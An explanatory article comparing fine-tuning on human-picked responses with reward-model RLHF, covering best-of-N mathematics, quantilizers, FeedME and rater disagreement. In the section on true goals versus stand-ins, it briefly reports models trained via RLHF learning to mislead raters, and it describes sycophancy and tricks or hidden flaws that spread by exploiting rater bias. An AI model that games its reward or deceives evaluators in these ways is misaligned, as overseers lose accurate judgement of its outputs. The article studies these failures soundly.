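# Training on a human's choice among sampled responses, compared with training on a learned reward model

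## How can a person's choice among several responses train a model?

One way to improve a language model is to sample several responses to the same prompt, ask a person which is best, and change the model so that responses like the chosen one become more likely. Developers can train the model on the person's pick directly, or they can use the pick to train a second model, called a reward model, which learns to predict such picks and then scores new responses in the person's place. The two methods differ in cost, how much the model learns from each pick, and what can go wrong.

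Training a model on a person's choice among responses belongs to the wider field of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the term for any approach in which human feedback defines the objective of a reinforcement learning system, but note that in practice people often associate it with reward models. RLHF is now one part of post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces RLHF's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning. Lambert says human comparisons work so well as training data partly because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

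### The terms

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, written π(y|x) for a response y to a prompt x. Researchers call a model viewed this way a *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the prompt is the situation and the response is the action. *Sampling* means drawing the tokens one after another according to their probabilities, so four runs on one prompt normally give four different responses.

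*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the policy on examples to imitate. For each prompt x with a target response y, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss −log π(y|x), which is small when the policy gives the target a high probability. The loss has no term for bad responses, which are not used in training.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy on its own responses, without a target. Something outside the policy assigns each response a number, called the reward. The algorithm then raises the probability of responses whose reward was higher than expected and lowers the probability of those whose reward was lower. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in the early language-model work described below, updates the policy in small steps so that no single batch of rewards changes it very much.

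A *reward model* is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Developers usually build it from a copy of the language model, since it also has to process language. They train it on human judgements so that responses people prefer get higher numbers.

All of this training moves the policy away from where it started, and developers want to know how far. They keep a copy of the starting policy as the *reference model*, here ρ, and measure the *KL divergence* from it:

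$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}\right]$$

The trained policy's divergence from the reference model is an average over responses sampled from the trained policy. For each response, we divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the reference model, then take the natural logarithm, so the result is in nats. Suppose training moves all the probability onto responses that used to have half of it between them, and doubles the probability of each. The ratio is then 2 for every sampled response, and the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If training leaves the policy unchanged, the divergence is zero.

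### One pick, three ways to use it

Suppose a model samples four responses to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" A is correct but dense, B is correct and clear, C fluently gives the wrong explanation that the sky reflects the sea, and D rambles. A person reads all four and picks B.

The simplest use of the pick is fine-tuning on winners. The developer adds the prompt and response B to a training set with the winners from many other prompts, discards A, C and D, and uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning to lower −log π(B|x). In the standard version of this recipe, usually called rejection sampling, a reward model chooses the winners. Lambert lists the stages: select prompts and train a reward model, generate several responses per prompt, rank them by score, and fine-tune the starting model on the top ones. A person can replace the reward model without changing the rest, but the developer can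 then select winners only within each prompt, because a pick compares responses to one prompt and comes with no score comparable with picks for other prompts. Lambert's worked example, with five prompts and four scored responses each, shows how selecting within prompts differs from selecting across them. Keeping the best response to every prompt gives winners with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the five highest scores in the whole table gives two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best response was mediocre.

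A second use is to treat the pick itself as the reward. B earns 1 and the others earn 0. The average over the four is 1/4, and a simple reinforcement learning rule subtracts that average before it updates the policy, so the update follows

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\nabla\log\pi(B|x)-\tfrac{1}{4}\big[\nabla\log\pi(A|x)+\nabla\log\pi(C|x)+\nabla\log\pi(D|x)\big]$$

where ∇ stands for the direction in which the weights must change to make a response more likely. The update pushes B up as before, and it also pushes the three losers down. A click in a product can serve in the same way. The user sees one response and presses thumbs up or thumbs down, and the press becomes the reward, though there are then no rival responses to compare it with. Many applications now collect such signals during everyday use. According to Lambert, it depends on the application whether they go directly into training or only serve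 to evaluate models.

Direct human reward is an older idea than the learned reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two systems from before the era of language models, TAMER and COACH, which used a person's feedback in place of quantities that a reinforcement learning algorithm would otherwise have to estimate. TAMER treated the feedback as the long-run value of an action, while COACH treated it as the amount by which an action beat the policy's usual behaviour. Training a policy on feedback without a reward model then became rare for a long time, and has attracted new interest mainly for language models. Part of that interest is in direct alignment algorithms, which update the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

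The third way to use the person's choice is to train a reward model, a network that scores responses. The choice of B becomes one training example, which adjusts the network to score B higher and A, C and D lower. After thousands of such examples from many prompts, the network can score new responses to new prompts that no person has read. Developers can use these scores as the reward in reinforcement learning or to rank responses in rejection sampling. Kaufmann and colleagues list several benefits of training the reward model separately from the policy. Training the reward model is an ordinary supervised problem, developers can test it before any policy depends on it, and the policy can keep training on unlabelled prompts without further human choices.

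The phrase "best-of-N" causes some confusion here because it usually refers to a way of using a finished system, in which the model produces N responses, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. This procedure uses extra computing power on one query and, as Lambert stresses, does not modify the underlying model. In the first two paths above, a person chooses the response and the choice changes the model's weights, so the next response to a similar prompt comes from a different policy.

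### Ziegler's choice among four

In an early example of training on human choices among several responses, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). Two tasks were to continue a book excerpt, either in a positive and happy tone or with vivid description. The other two were to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. For each prompt, a labeler hired through Scale AI picked the best of four responses.

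In earlier trials, people had trouble giving consistent, fine-grained absolute scores. Experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as such scores. Labelers saw four options instead of two so that the effort of reading and understanding the prompt was spread over more responses.

The reward model r learned from these picks through a softmax loss. If the labeler picked option b out of the four responses, the loss is

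$$\text{loss}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3}e^{r(x,y_i)}}\right]$$

(The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, as a quantity to maximise.) The fraction turns the four scores into four probabilities that sum to one. For the response the labeler picked, it gives the probability of that pick under the Luce choice rule, a model of noisy choice in which people pick each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Training makes the labelers' actual picks as probable as possible.

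In the example of the four answers about the sky, an untrained reward model that gives every answer a score of 0 assigns each a probability of 1/4, so the loss is log 4, about 1.39. If training raises the score of B, the chosen answer, to 2 and leaves the others at 0, the probability of B becomes e²/(e² + 3), about 0.71, and the loss falls to 0.34. Following the derivative of the loss, training raises the chosen answer's score in proportion to one minus its current probability and lowers each other answer's score in proportion to that answer's probability. At the start, the weights are +3/4 for B and −1/4 for each of the others. These are the same weights as in the direct-reward update, but they apply to the scores of a separate network instead of to the policy. They shrink as that network learns to predict the person's choice, and B's weight is only 0.29 once its probability reaches 0.71.

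Adding 5 to all four scores leaves every probability in the formula unchanged, so the loss constrains only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Labelers never compared responses to different prompts, so whether a score of 2 means the same thing on two prompts depends on how the network generalises. Ziegler and colleagues set the overall scale by normalising the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on responses from the reference model.

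They then trained the policy with PPO. The reward was the score minus a penalty for drift:

$$\text{reward}=r(x,y)-\beta\,\big[\log\pi(y|x)-\log\rho(y|x)\big]$$

Averaged over responses, the second term is β times the KL divergence. This penalty keeps the policy's responses varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In the style tasks, it also had to keep the continuations coherent and on topic, because the labelers judged only style. β was tuned to hold the divergence at 10 nats for positive tone and 6 nats for description. At 10 nats, the policy's responses were, in the geometric mean, about 22,000 times as likely as before, or about 1.5 times as likely per token over a 24-token continuation.

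A reward model was attractive in these runs because it let the policy train on many responses for each human choice. Training the policy took 2 million sampled responses, but the style tasks needed only 5,000 human picks, or one for every 400 responses. Labelers preferred the resulting model to the untuned one for 88% of excerpts on positive tone and 86% on description, and using 10,000 or 20,000 picks did no better. Summarization took more picks, up to 60,000.

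For summarization, labelers also had to choose among responses from the current version of the policy, usually called *on-policy data*. A reward model trained only on the original model's responses has to score quite different ones once the policy has changed. Ziegler and colleagues therefore kept sampling new responses from the policy during training, sent them to the labelers, and retrained the reward model 19 times. For about 65% of the texts, labelers preferred the resulting summaries to those produced using a reward model trained only on the original model's responses, although individual training runs varied enough that some of the gap may be noise. On-policy data made no visible difference on the style tasks. Sampling, labeling and training at the same time was also hard to debug and made it hard to catch careless labelers in time, so the team recommended collecting choices in batches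 instead.

### FeedME and the 7 out of 7 rule

OpenAI extended the reward-model approach to general instructions with InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, labelers wrote example responses, and supervised fine-tuning on these produced a starting policy. Next, labelers ranked sets of four to nine sampled responses, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, PPO trained the policy on the reward model's scores, with a KL penalty to limit overoptimisation. Overoptimisation occurs when a policy is optimised so far for a proxy measure that its performance on the true goal stops improving or gets worse.

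The reward model's loss is a close relative of Ziegler's. Ouyang and colleagues split every ranking into pairs, six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine, and for each pair used

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l the other one, and σ the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With only two options the softmax formula reduces to exactly this.

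The InstructGPT models that customers could use did not go through the same three steps. A footnote in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) mentions that the deployed versions used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method". OpenAI later named the method FeedME and described it as supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. OpenAI used this method, with no reinforcement learning on a reward model, to train text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. Many outside researchers had for months attributed the behaviour of text-davinci-002 to RLHF. OpenAI did use PPO to train its successor, text-davinci-003.

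With FeedME, a leading developer shipped products trained to imitate responses that people approved of. However, the labelers applied a threshold on an absolute scale rather than choosing among N responses to one prompt, and the two rules keep different data. If all four responses to a prompt are poor, a threshold keeps none of them, while a pick still produces a winner that the policy learns to imitate. If all four are excellent, the threshold keeps all four and the pick keeps one. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a comparison is only better than the alternatives shown, and every one of them may be wrong. But a threshold depends on the kind of absolute score that Ziegler and colleagues had found people unable to give consistently.

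It is also unclear how much FeedME depended on reward models. Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT team, said that the highly rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. OpenAI did not say how it had trained those earlier models. If some of them had gone through reinforcement learning, a reward model helped shape the text that text-davinci-002 learned to imitate, and people only filtered that text.

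### The true goal, the human judgement and the stand-in

In each of these cases, the developers wanted something they could not put directly into training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities that people often conflate when discussing RLHF.

The first, which they write R\*, is what developers truly want, such as a correct answer or a program that works. Finding it out may take several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale. The second, R^human, is the judgement that developers get in practice, typically from one person in limited time. Such a person takes shortcuts and overlooks subtle errors, and may approve a flawed response because it is assertive, long, or sycophantic, meaning that it tells people what they like to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. The third,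 R^train, is the automatic stand-in that scores responses during training, usually a reward model. Since it learns from human judgements, it takes over their weaknesses. (In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, training against such a stand-in made wrong answers more convincing to people.)

On a common scale, the distance from the stand-in to the true goal splits into two parts:

$$R^{\text{train}}-R^{*}=\underbrace{(R^{\text{train}}-R^{\text{human}})}_{\text{reward-model error}}+\underbrace{(R^{\text{human}}-R^{*})}_{\text{rater error}}$$

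*Rater error* is the gap between human picks and the true goal. Some of it is random noise, which tends to cancel out over many picks. For example, a tired labeler picks the rambling answer D but would pick B tomorrow. Another part is bias, a systematic error that raters share. If most people find the story about the sea convincing, C will keep beating B no matter how many people vote.

Ziegler and colleagues found an example of systematic rater error when they trained a model to summarize text. Labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written reference summaries for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles, but the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Copying did keep the summaries accurate. In a check of 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 and 29 contained only supported statements. The labelers had also not been told to penalize copying.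 But checking whether a sentence appears in the source is quick, and Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labelers had not evaluated the quality they wanted the model to learn. This error can't be attributed to the reward model, because the labelers themselves preferred the copied summaries.

*Reward-model error* is the gap between the reward model's scores and the judgements that people would give. It can occur on responses that no one has looked at. If the picked answers in the training data happen to be longer than the others, the reward model may give a high score to a long, empty answer that any labeler would reject on sight. The drift that made Ziegler and colleagues collect fresh picks also causes this error, because the policy starts to produce responses that are rare in the reward model's training data, and the scores for those responses are unreliable.

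Fine-tuning on the chosen responses, or using the choices directly as reward, introduces only the raters' errors into the training signal, because a person makes every judgement. A reward model learns the raters' errors and adds its own. Ten times as many choices from the same raters should bring the reward model closer to their judgement, but would not reduce the bias they share.

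## What does a model learn from being trained on the winners?

With enough examples and a flexible enough network, the loss in supervised fine-tuning is lowest when the policy gives each response as often as it occurs in the examples. A policy fine-tuned on winners therefore moves towards the distribution of winners. It learns to produce on the first attempt the kind of response a person would have picked from N attempts.

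### The distribution of winners

Suppose a person could rank all possible responses to a prompt from worst to best, and always picked the best of the N samples. Let F(y) be the share of the reference model's responses that are no better than y. F is 0.5 for a middling response and close to 1 for one of the best. For y to win, one of the N samples has to be y and the other N − 1 all have to be worse. The probability of y among the winners is then

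$$\pi_N(y|x)=N\,\rho(y|x)\,F(y)^{N-1}$$

so picking multiplies the old probability of each response by N·F^(N−1). With four samples the factor is 4 for the very best response, 1/2 for the median one and 0.004 for one at the tenth percentile. It equals 1 at the 63rd percentile, so the best 37% of responses become more common and all others become rarer. The best quarter of what the model used to write makes up 68% of the winners, and the worst quarter makes up 0.4%. With 64 samples only the best 6% gain.

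The formula assumes that the model never gives the same response twice. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives an exact version for models that do. The paper uses a reward model as the judge, but the derivation needs only a ranking, so a person with consistent preferences would produce the same distribution.

The KL divergence from the reference model is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of the factor, which is log N + (N − 1)·E[log F]. For a winner, F behaves like the largest of N random numbers between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of that largest number averages −1/N. This gives

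$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N,\rho)=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

or 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 3.17 nats for N = 64. The divergence grows slowly with N. Ziegler and colleagues let their positive-tone policy drift 10 nats from the reference model, and a single pick would have to be among about 60,000 responses to move a policy that far.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. With four samples, the better answer wins 15 times out of 16, and the true divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. With more samples, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. The formula is nearly exact when N² times the probability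 of the most likely response is far below 1, which is realistic for answers several sentences long but not for yes-or-no answers.

The same judge would prefer the winner of N samples to a fresh response from the reference model N times out of N + 1, because the fresh response comes out ahead only if it is the best of all N + 1 draws. That is 80% for four samples and 98.5% for 64. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, a paper on training models to imitate best-of-N, proves that no other policy gets a higher win rate for the same KL divergence from the reference model.

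Only ranks enter into any of this. A winner that is slightly better than the runner-up gets the same boost as one that is correct where the other three are wrong. Sessa and colleagues make the point precisely by comparing picking with the objective that Ziegler and colleagues used, average reward minus β times the KL divergence. The policy that maximises that objective is

$$\pi(y|x)\propto\rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

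If the reward is log F(y) and β is 1/(N − 1), the right-hand side becomes ρ·F^(N−1), which is the distribution of winners. Training on the pick among four responses is thus equivalent to reinforcement learning with β = 1/3 and the log of a response's percentile as the reward. That reward rises by 3.9 between the first percentile and the median, but only 0.69 between the median and the top. Training on winners therefore does more to remove bad responses than to single out excellent ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the policy less likely to exploit flaws in the judge.

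Fine-tuning may not reach this distribution in practice. Sessa and colleagues compared several ways of training a summarization model towards the best-of-8 distribution, with a reward model as judge. Imitating the winners alone improved the average rank of the summaries less than a method that also trained on the policy's own samples and their estimated ranks. The imitation loss penalizes a policy severely for giving a winner too little probability, but only mildly for leaving some probability on losers, so the trained policy tends to be more spread out than the distribution of winners.

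### No response can gain more than N-fold

The factor N·F^(N−1) is at most N. The same limit holds however the person chooses, because a response can win only if it is among the N samples, and the probability of that is at most N times its probability in a single sample. So one round of picks among four responses can make a response at most four times as likely, even if the person is careless, biased or deceived.

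This limit connects training on winners with an older proposal in AI safety. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed *quantilizers* as an alternative to systems that always take the highest-scoring action. A q-quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by score, and chooses at random from the top fraction q. Because it only discards actions and scales up the probabilities of the rest, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If actions do some harm that the score leaves out, the average harm can also grow by at most that factor. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives a maximum of 10 times the base distribution's expected harm for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

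The same reasoning applies to picks, with N in place of 1/q. Suppose one in 1,000 programs written by the reference model has a security hole that raters cannot see. If the programs with the hole look more elegant, raters will favour them. After one round of picks among four, at most four in 1,000 programs will have the hole.

Best-of-4 and a 0.25-quantilizer can each make a response at most 4 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The quantilizer gives the full factor of 4 to every response in the top quarter, so its responses rank at the 87.5th percentile on average, compared with the 80th for best-of-4. It also drifts further from the base distribution, by log 4 (1.39) nats instead of 0.64. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's result that no strategy has a better worst-case guarantee than a quantilizer if all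 we know about the hidden cost is that its average is low under the base distribution.

However, the guarantee holds only if the hidden part of performance can be very bad but not very good. If it can also be very good, the base distribution may look acceptable on average only because large hidden benefits in some responses offset hidden harm in others. Selection can then keep the harm and lose the benefits. Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks, using human demonstrations as the base distribution and a score that differed from the true goal. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the true goal than agents trained to maximise the score, but they clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations in only one.

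### Several rounds

Developers usually run more than one round. They fine-tune on the winners, sample new responses from the updated policy, collect new picks and fine-tune again. Sessa and colleagues point out that applying best-of-N to a best-of-N distribution is the same as applying best-of-N² to the original distribution. M rounds are therefore equivalent to a single pick among N^M responses.

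Suppose people always choose a response that contains a certain trick, such as a reassuring closing line, and the reference model uses the trick in 1% of its responses. A response with the trick wins whenever at least one of the four samples contains it, so the trick's share after one round is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. If the policy learns the distribution of winners exactly each time, the next rounds go as follows.

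| Rounds of picks among four | Equivalent single pick | Largest possible gain | KL divergence (nats) | Responses with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best of 4 | 4-fold | 0.64 | 4% |
| 2 | best of 16 | 16-fold | 1.84 | 15% |
| 3 | best of 64 | 64-fold | 3.17 | 47% |
| 4 | best of 256 | 256-fold | 4.55 | 92% |

Over three rounds, a person reads only 12 responses per prompt, but the effect on the policy is the same as if they had picked from 64. Eight rounds take the policy past the 10 nats of KL divergence that Ziegler and colleagues allowed. By then, any one response can become up to about 65,000 times as likely as it was at the start, so the limit does not protect against a trick that started at 1%.

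Fresh sampling weakens the limit. If a developer samples from the reference model only once, the target remains the distribution of winners from that round, and the fourfold limit still applies however long the model trains on those picks. MIRI mentions a related weakness of quantilizers, which behave poorly in repeated games.

### When the picks are noisy

People don't always pick the response they would rank highest. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens to a model trained repeatedly on noisy picks. The same mathematics applies to text, but they had image generators in mind. Midjourney, for example, shows four images for each prompt, users choose one to enlarge, and the enlarged images end up in a public dataset on which others can train.

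They assume that people follow the Luce choice rule, with r(y) as the value that response y has for the person. One round then multiplies the probability of y by

$$H(y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{N\,e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}e^{r(y_i)}}\right]$$

where the average is over the other N − 1 samples. The fraction is N times the probability that the person picks y from the group, so H lies between 0 and N and the N-fold limit holds as before.

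Noise slows the spread of the trick but does not stop it. If responses with the trick have a value of 2 and all others have a value of 0, a person who sees one response with the trick and three without it picks the one with the trick 71% of the time. Starting from 1%, the share of responses with the trick rises to about 3%, 8%, 20%, 46% and 77% over five rounds. With noiseless picks, it reached 92% after four.

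The formula becomes simpler when the person chooses from a very large number of candidates. The sum in the denominator settles down to its average, and H(y) approaches e^r(y) divided by the average of e^r over the policy's responses. Each round then multiplies the probability of every response by e^r(y) and rescales, so after t rounds

$$\pi_t(y|x)\propto\rho(y|x)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$$

This solves the regularised objective given earlier, with β = 1/t. In this limit, ten rounds of imitating the picks produce the same policy as reinforcement learning on the person's own values r with a KL penalty of β = 0.1. The developer doesn't have to write down a reward or train a model to predict one. Each further round in effect lowers β, so a developer who keeps going weakens the penalty without having decided to.

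With four candidates the equivalence is only approximate, because no response's probability can more than quadruple in a round. This is why Ferbach and colleagues describe using few candidates as a form of regularisation. Noise in the person's choices also limits the gain. With unlimited candidates, a noiseless picker would choose the trick every time and raise it from 1% to 100% in one round, while a person who follows the Luce rule with the values above would raise it only to about 7%.

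### The loss of variety

Ferbach and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how fast the picks improve the policy. If r\* is the highest value that any response has, the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}\left[e^{r}\right]}{e^{r^*}}$$

The improvement depends on the variance in value among the policy's responses. Training on the person's pick changes the policy a lot when the four samples differ widely in value, but if the person considers them equally good, the pick is random and the policy doesn't change on average. Each round that favours the better responses makes the worse ones rarer, so the variance falls towards zero as the average value approaches the maximum.

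The end point is the starting policy restricted to the responses with the highest value, provided those responses had some probability to begin with. Their relative proportions stay the same. If people are indifferent between a hundred ways of explaining why the sky is blue, all hundred can remain. Anything that people like slightly less disappears, including good answers, because the process turns small preferences into large differences in probability. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and differ in value by 0.1, so that a person would choose the better one 52.5% of the time. After 50 rounds with many candidates, the better one is 148 times as likely as the other.

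Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the result with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. In each round the generator produced 50,000 images, simulated human choices under the Luce rule reduced them to 2,500, and the team retrained the generator on those. An image classifier with 92% accuracy supplied the values. In one experiment an image's value depended on the classifier's estimated probability that it showed a plane, and within ten rounds the generator was producing almost nothing but planes.

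A second experiment is closer to what might go wrong with human choices. Each image's value was the classifier's confidence in its top predicted class, so no class had an explicit advantage. The class shares still grew more unequal, because the classifier was systematically more confident about some classes than others. Precision, a measure of how realistic the samples are, went up. A developer who inspected the images one at a time would have seen an improvement and missed the loss of variety.

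A rater who rewards confident writing could similarly lead a language model to favour the topics and opinions it already writes about confidently. The experiment does not test this, since it used images and simulated choices.

Both results assume that preferences stay fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) consider users whose preferences shift towards what the model shows them. If the model trains only on picked outputs, a single output eventually dominates, and an early advantage decides which one. The dominant output may be one the model happened to produce slightly more often at the beginning, and people may come to like it because they have seen so much of it.

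### Mixing in reference data

The usual remedy is to combine the winners in every round with examples from a fixed source, such as human-written responses or samples from the reference model. If a share α of the training examples comes from the reference model, the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}=\alpha\,\rho+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_t H$$

Ferbach and colleagues repeated the classifier-confidence experiment using two real images for every picked one. The class shares stayed roughly equal, and the average value still rose before levelling off.

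Reference data can keep the trick rare if its fraction α is above 1 − 1/N, which is 75% for four candidates. While the trick is rare, picking can multiply its share by up to N, and mixing then multiplies this contribution by 1 − α. If N(1 − α) is less than 1, each round adds less than the one before, and the share levels off near its starting point. If it is greater than 1, a rare response that always wins spreads until it is common. With four candidates and noiseless picks, the trick that started at 1% settles at about 3% with 80% reference data and climbs to about 46% with 50%.

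Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, prove that the same threshold guarantees stability for the policy as a whole, even when raters have different tastes. Above this threshold, the policy converges to the same end point from any start. The distance between two policies is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses. With four candidates and 80% reference data, the distance to the end point shrinks by at least a fifth per round.

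Above the threshold, small errors in people's values also have only small effects. In the same example, if the value of every response changes by at most 0.1, the policy never moves by more than 0.1 on this measure, however long training continues. Without reference data, the process still converges, but an arbitrarily small change in the values can lead to an end point that has no response in common with the old one, because the policy eventually produces only the highest-valued response, however small its lead. A slight bias shared by all raters could therefore determine the outcome.

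Above the threshold, a permanent limit replaces the N-fold limit that repeated rounds eroded. Ferbach and colleagues' proof implies that with four candidates and 80% reference data, no response ever becomes more than four times as likely as it was in the reference model, and the KL divergence never exceeds log 4, or 1.39 nats. With 90% reference data, the limit is 1.5-fold. The limit applies to excellent responses as well as to tricks, so a developer can't make a rare skill common using 80% reference data from a model that seldom shows it. Human-written examples of the skill would get around this, because they change the fixed source of reference data.

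The threshold is sufficient for stability, but nobody has shown that it is necessary, and Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens below it. Their results suggest that it may be too strict when there are many candidates. With 64 candidates, it requires more than 98% reference data, but with an unlimited number, any positive share of reference data is enough for convergence, as long as the best responses had some probability at the start.

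Wei and colleagues find that reference data also helps when users' tastes change. With a large enough share of it, retraining has a single stable end point instead of several possible ones, and developers can influence where that point lies by choosing the data. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) argues that mixing in reference data helps but does not fully restore diversity. It proposes alternating between conflicting preferences from one round of retraining to the next, so that no single taste wins every time.

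### The case of text-davinci-002

The behaviour of one well-known language model, text-davinci-002, seems to match these results. Outside researchers noticed that it kept giving the same few answers to prompts that had many reasonable answers. Most of them blamed reinforcement learning on a reward model. After OpenAI disclosed that it had used FeedME instead, the narrowness looked like evidence that imitating approved responses is enough to make a model's answers less varied.

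However, keeping only top-rated samples, as FeedME does, should narrow a policy less than picking the best of N samples. If a fraction q of the samples for a prompt deserves the top rating and raters are consistent, the filter multiplies the probability of each of those samples by 1/q and removes the rest. This makes it a quantilizer, with the raters' scale as the score. A second round with the same threshold would change nothing, because every sample would already pass. Picking the best of N would keep favoring the best responses over good ones for as long as people see a difference. Noisy ratings would make the two methods differ less, because responses that pass the filter more reliably would then gain probability in every round.

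A more serious problem for this evidence is that we don't know how the earlier models that wrote most of the samples were trained. Similar narrowness has turned up in models trained by reinforcement learning on a reward model. If such models wrote the samples, text-davinci-002 may have copied their lack of variety. If models from earlier rounds of FeedME wrote them, the narrowing may have built up over several rounds of filtering. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to fine-tune a base model on picks from its own samples for a known number of rounds and measure the variety of its responses after each one.

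## How noisy is a human pick, and what does the noise do?

Two people who read the same four responses often pick different winners. Ziegler and colleagues checked a sample of 100 prompts that five hired labelers and two of the authors had all judged. The two authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time, both on positive tone and on summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 25% for random picks. The main text lists agreement between authors and hired labelers as 38% for tone and 46% for summaries. The appendix instead lists those figures for agreement among the labelers, and 44% and 38% for authors with labelers. In both versions, a hired labeler's pick matched another person's less than half the time.

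Agreement rates are higher when people compare only two responses, because they would agree 50% of the time by chance. Ouyang and colleagues found that the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group of labelers did so 77.3% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarization, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

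Later datasets show more disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two collections of paired responses to mostly real user requests. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs. In 39% of the pairs, they disagreed about which response was better, and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. The figure for HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each response separately, was 24%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

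### Why raters disagree

Much of this disagreement is a matter of taste. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and attributed the disagreement partly to length in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. In one pair, the responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32% of disputes, respectively, and prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation contributed to 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which some raters may have missed, contributed to only 14% and 24%.

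People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses a second time after three days. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, compared with at most 50% by chance. The sample is small, so the standard error is about five percentage points. Stable differences in taste between people can't explain any of this inconsistency. Responses that people had first called much better were preferred again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for those they had called slightly better.

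Close calls are common when all the candidates come from one policy. Lambert's *Preference Data* shows an example from ChatGPT in which the two responses are nearly the same. Some instructions also forbid ties. The legal experts who compared answers for *JudgmentBench* (2026) had to choose even if it "feels like a coin toss."

Sometimes there may be no preference to record. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks at people who scored the same chatbot exchange more than once. One person gave a routine greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The paper examines 44 cases in which a person's scores differed by at least 15 points, and in 25 of them it finds nothing in the content that could support a stable preference.

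### Position, presentation and fatigue

The order of two responses seems to have little effect on which one people choose. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports that the first response won 49.94% of 137,293 decisive votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous models. That dataset was built to be balanced, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. But *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) also found that people chose the second response almost exactly half the time when the order was random. Three language models judging the same pairs favoured the second response, one of them more than 60% of the time.

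Position may have a different effect in longer lists. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answering multiple-choice questions with the options in random order chose the first option 20.9% of the time, rather than the expected 25%. Picking among sampled responses is a different task, so this bias may not carry over. If it does, randomising the order turns it into ordinary noise, because every kind of response is equally likely to come first.

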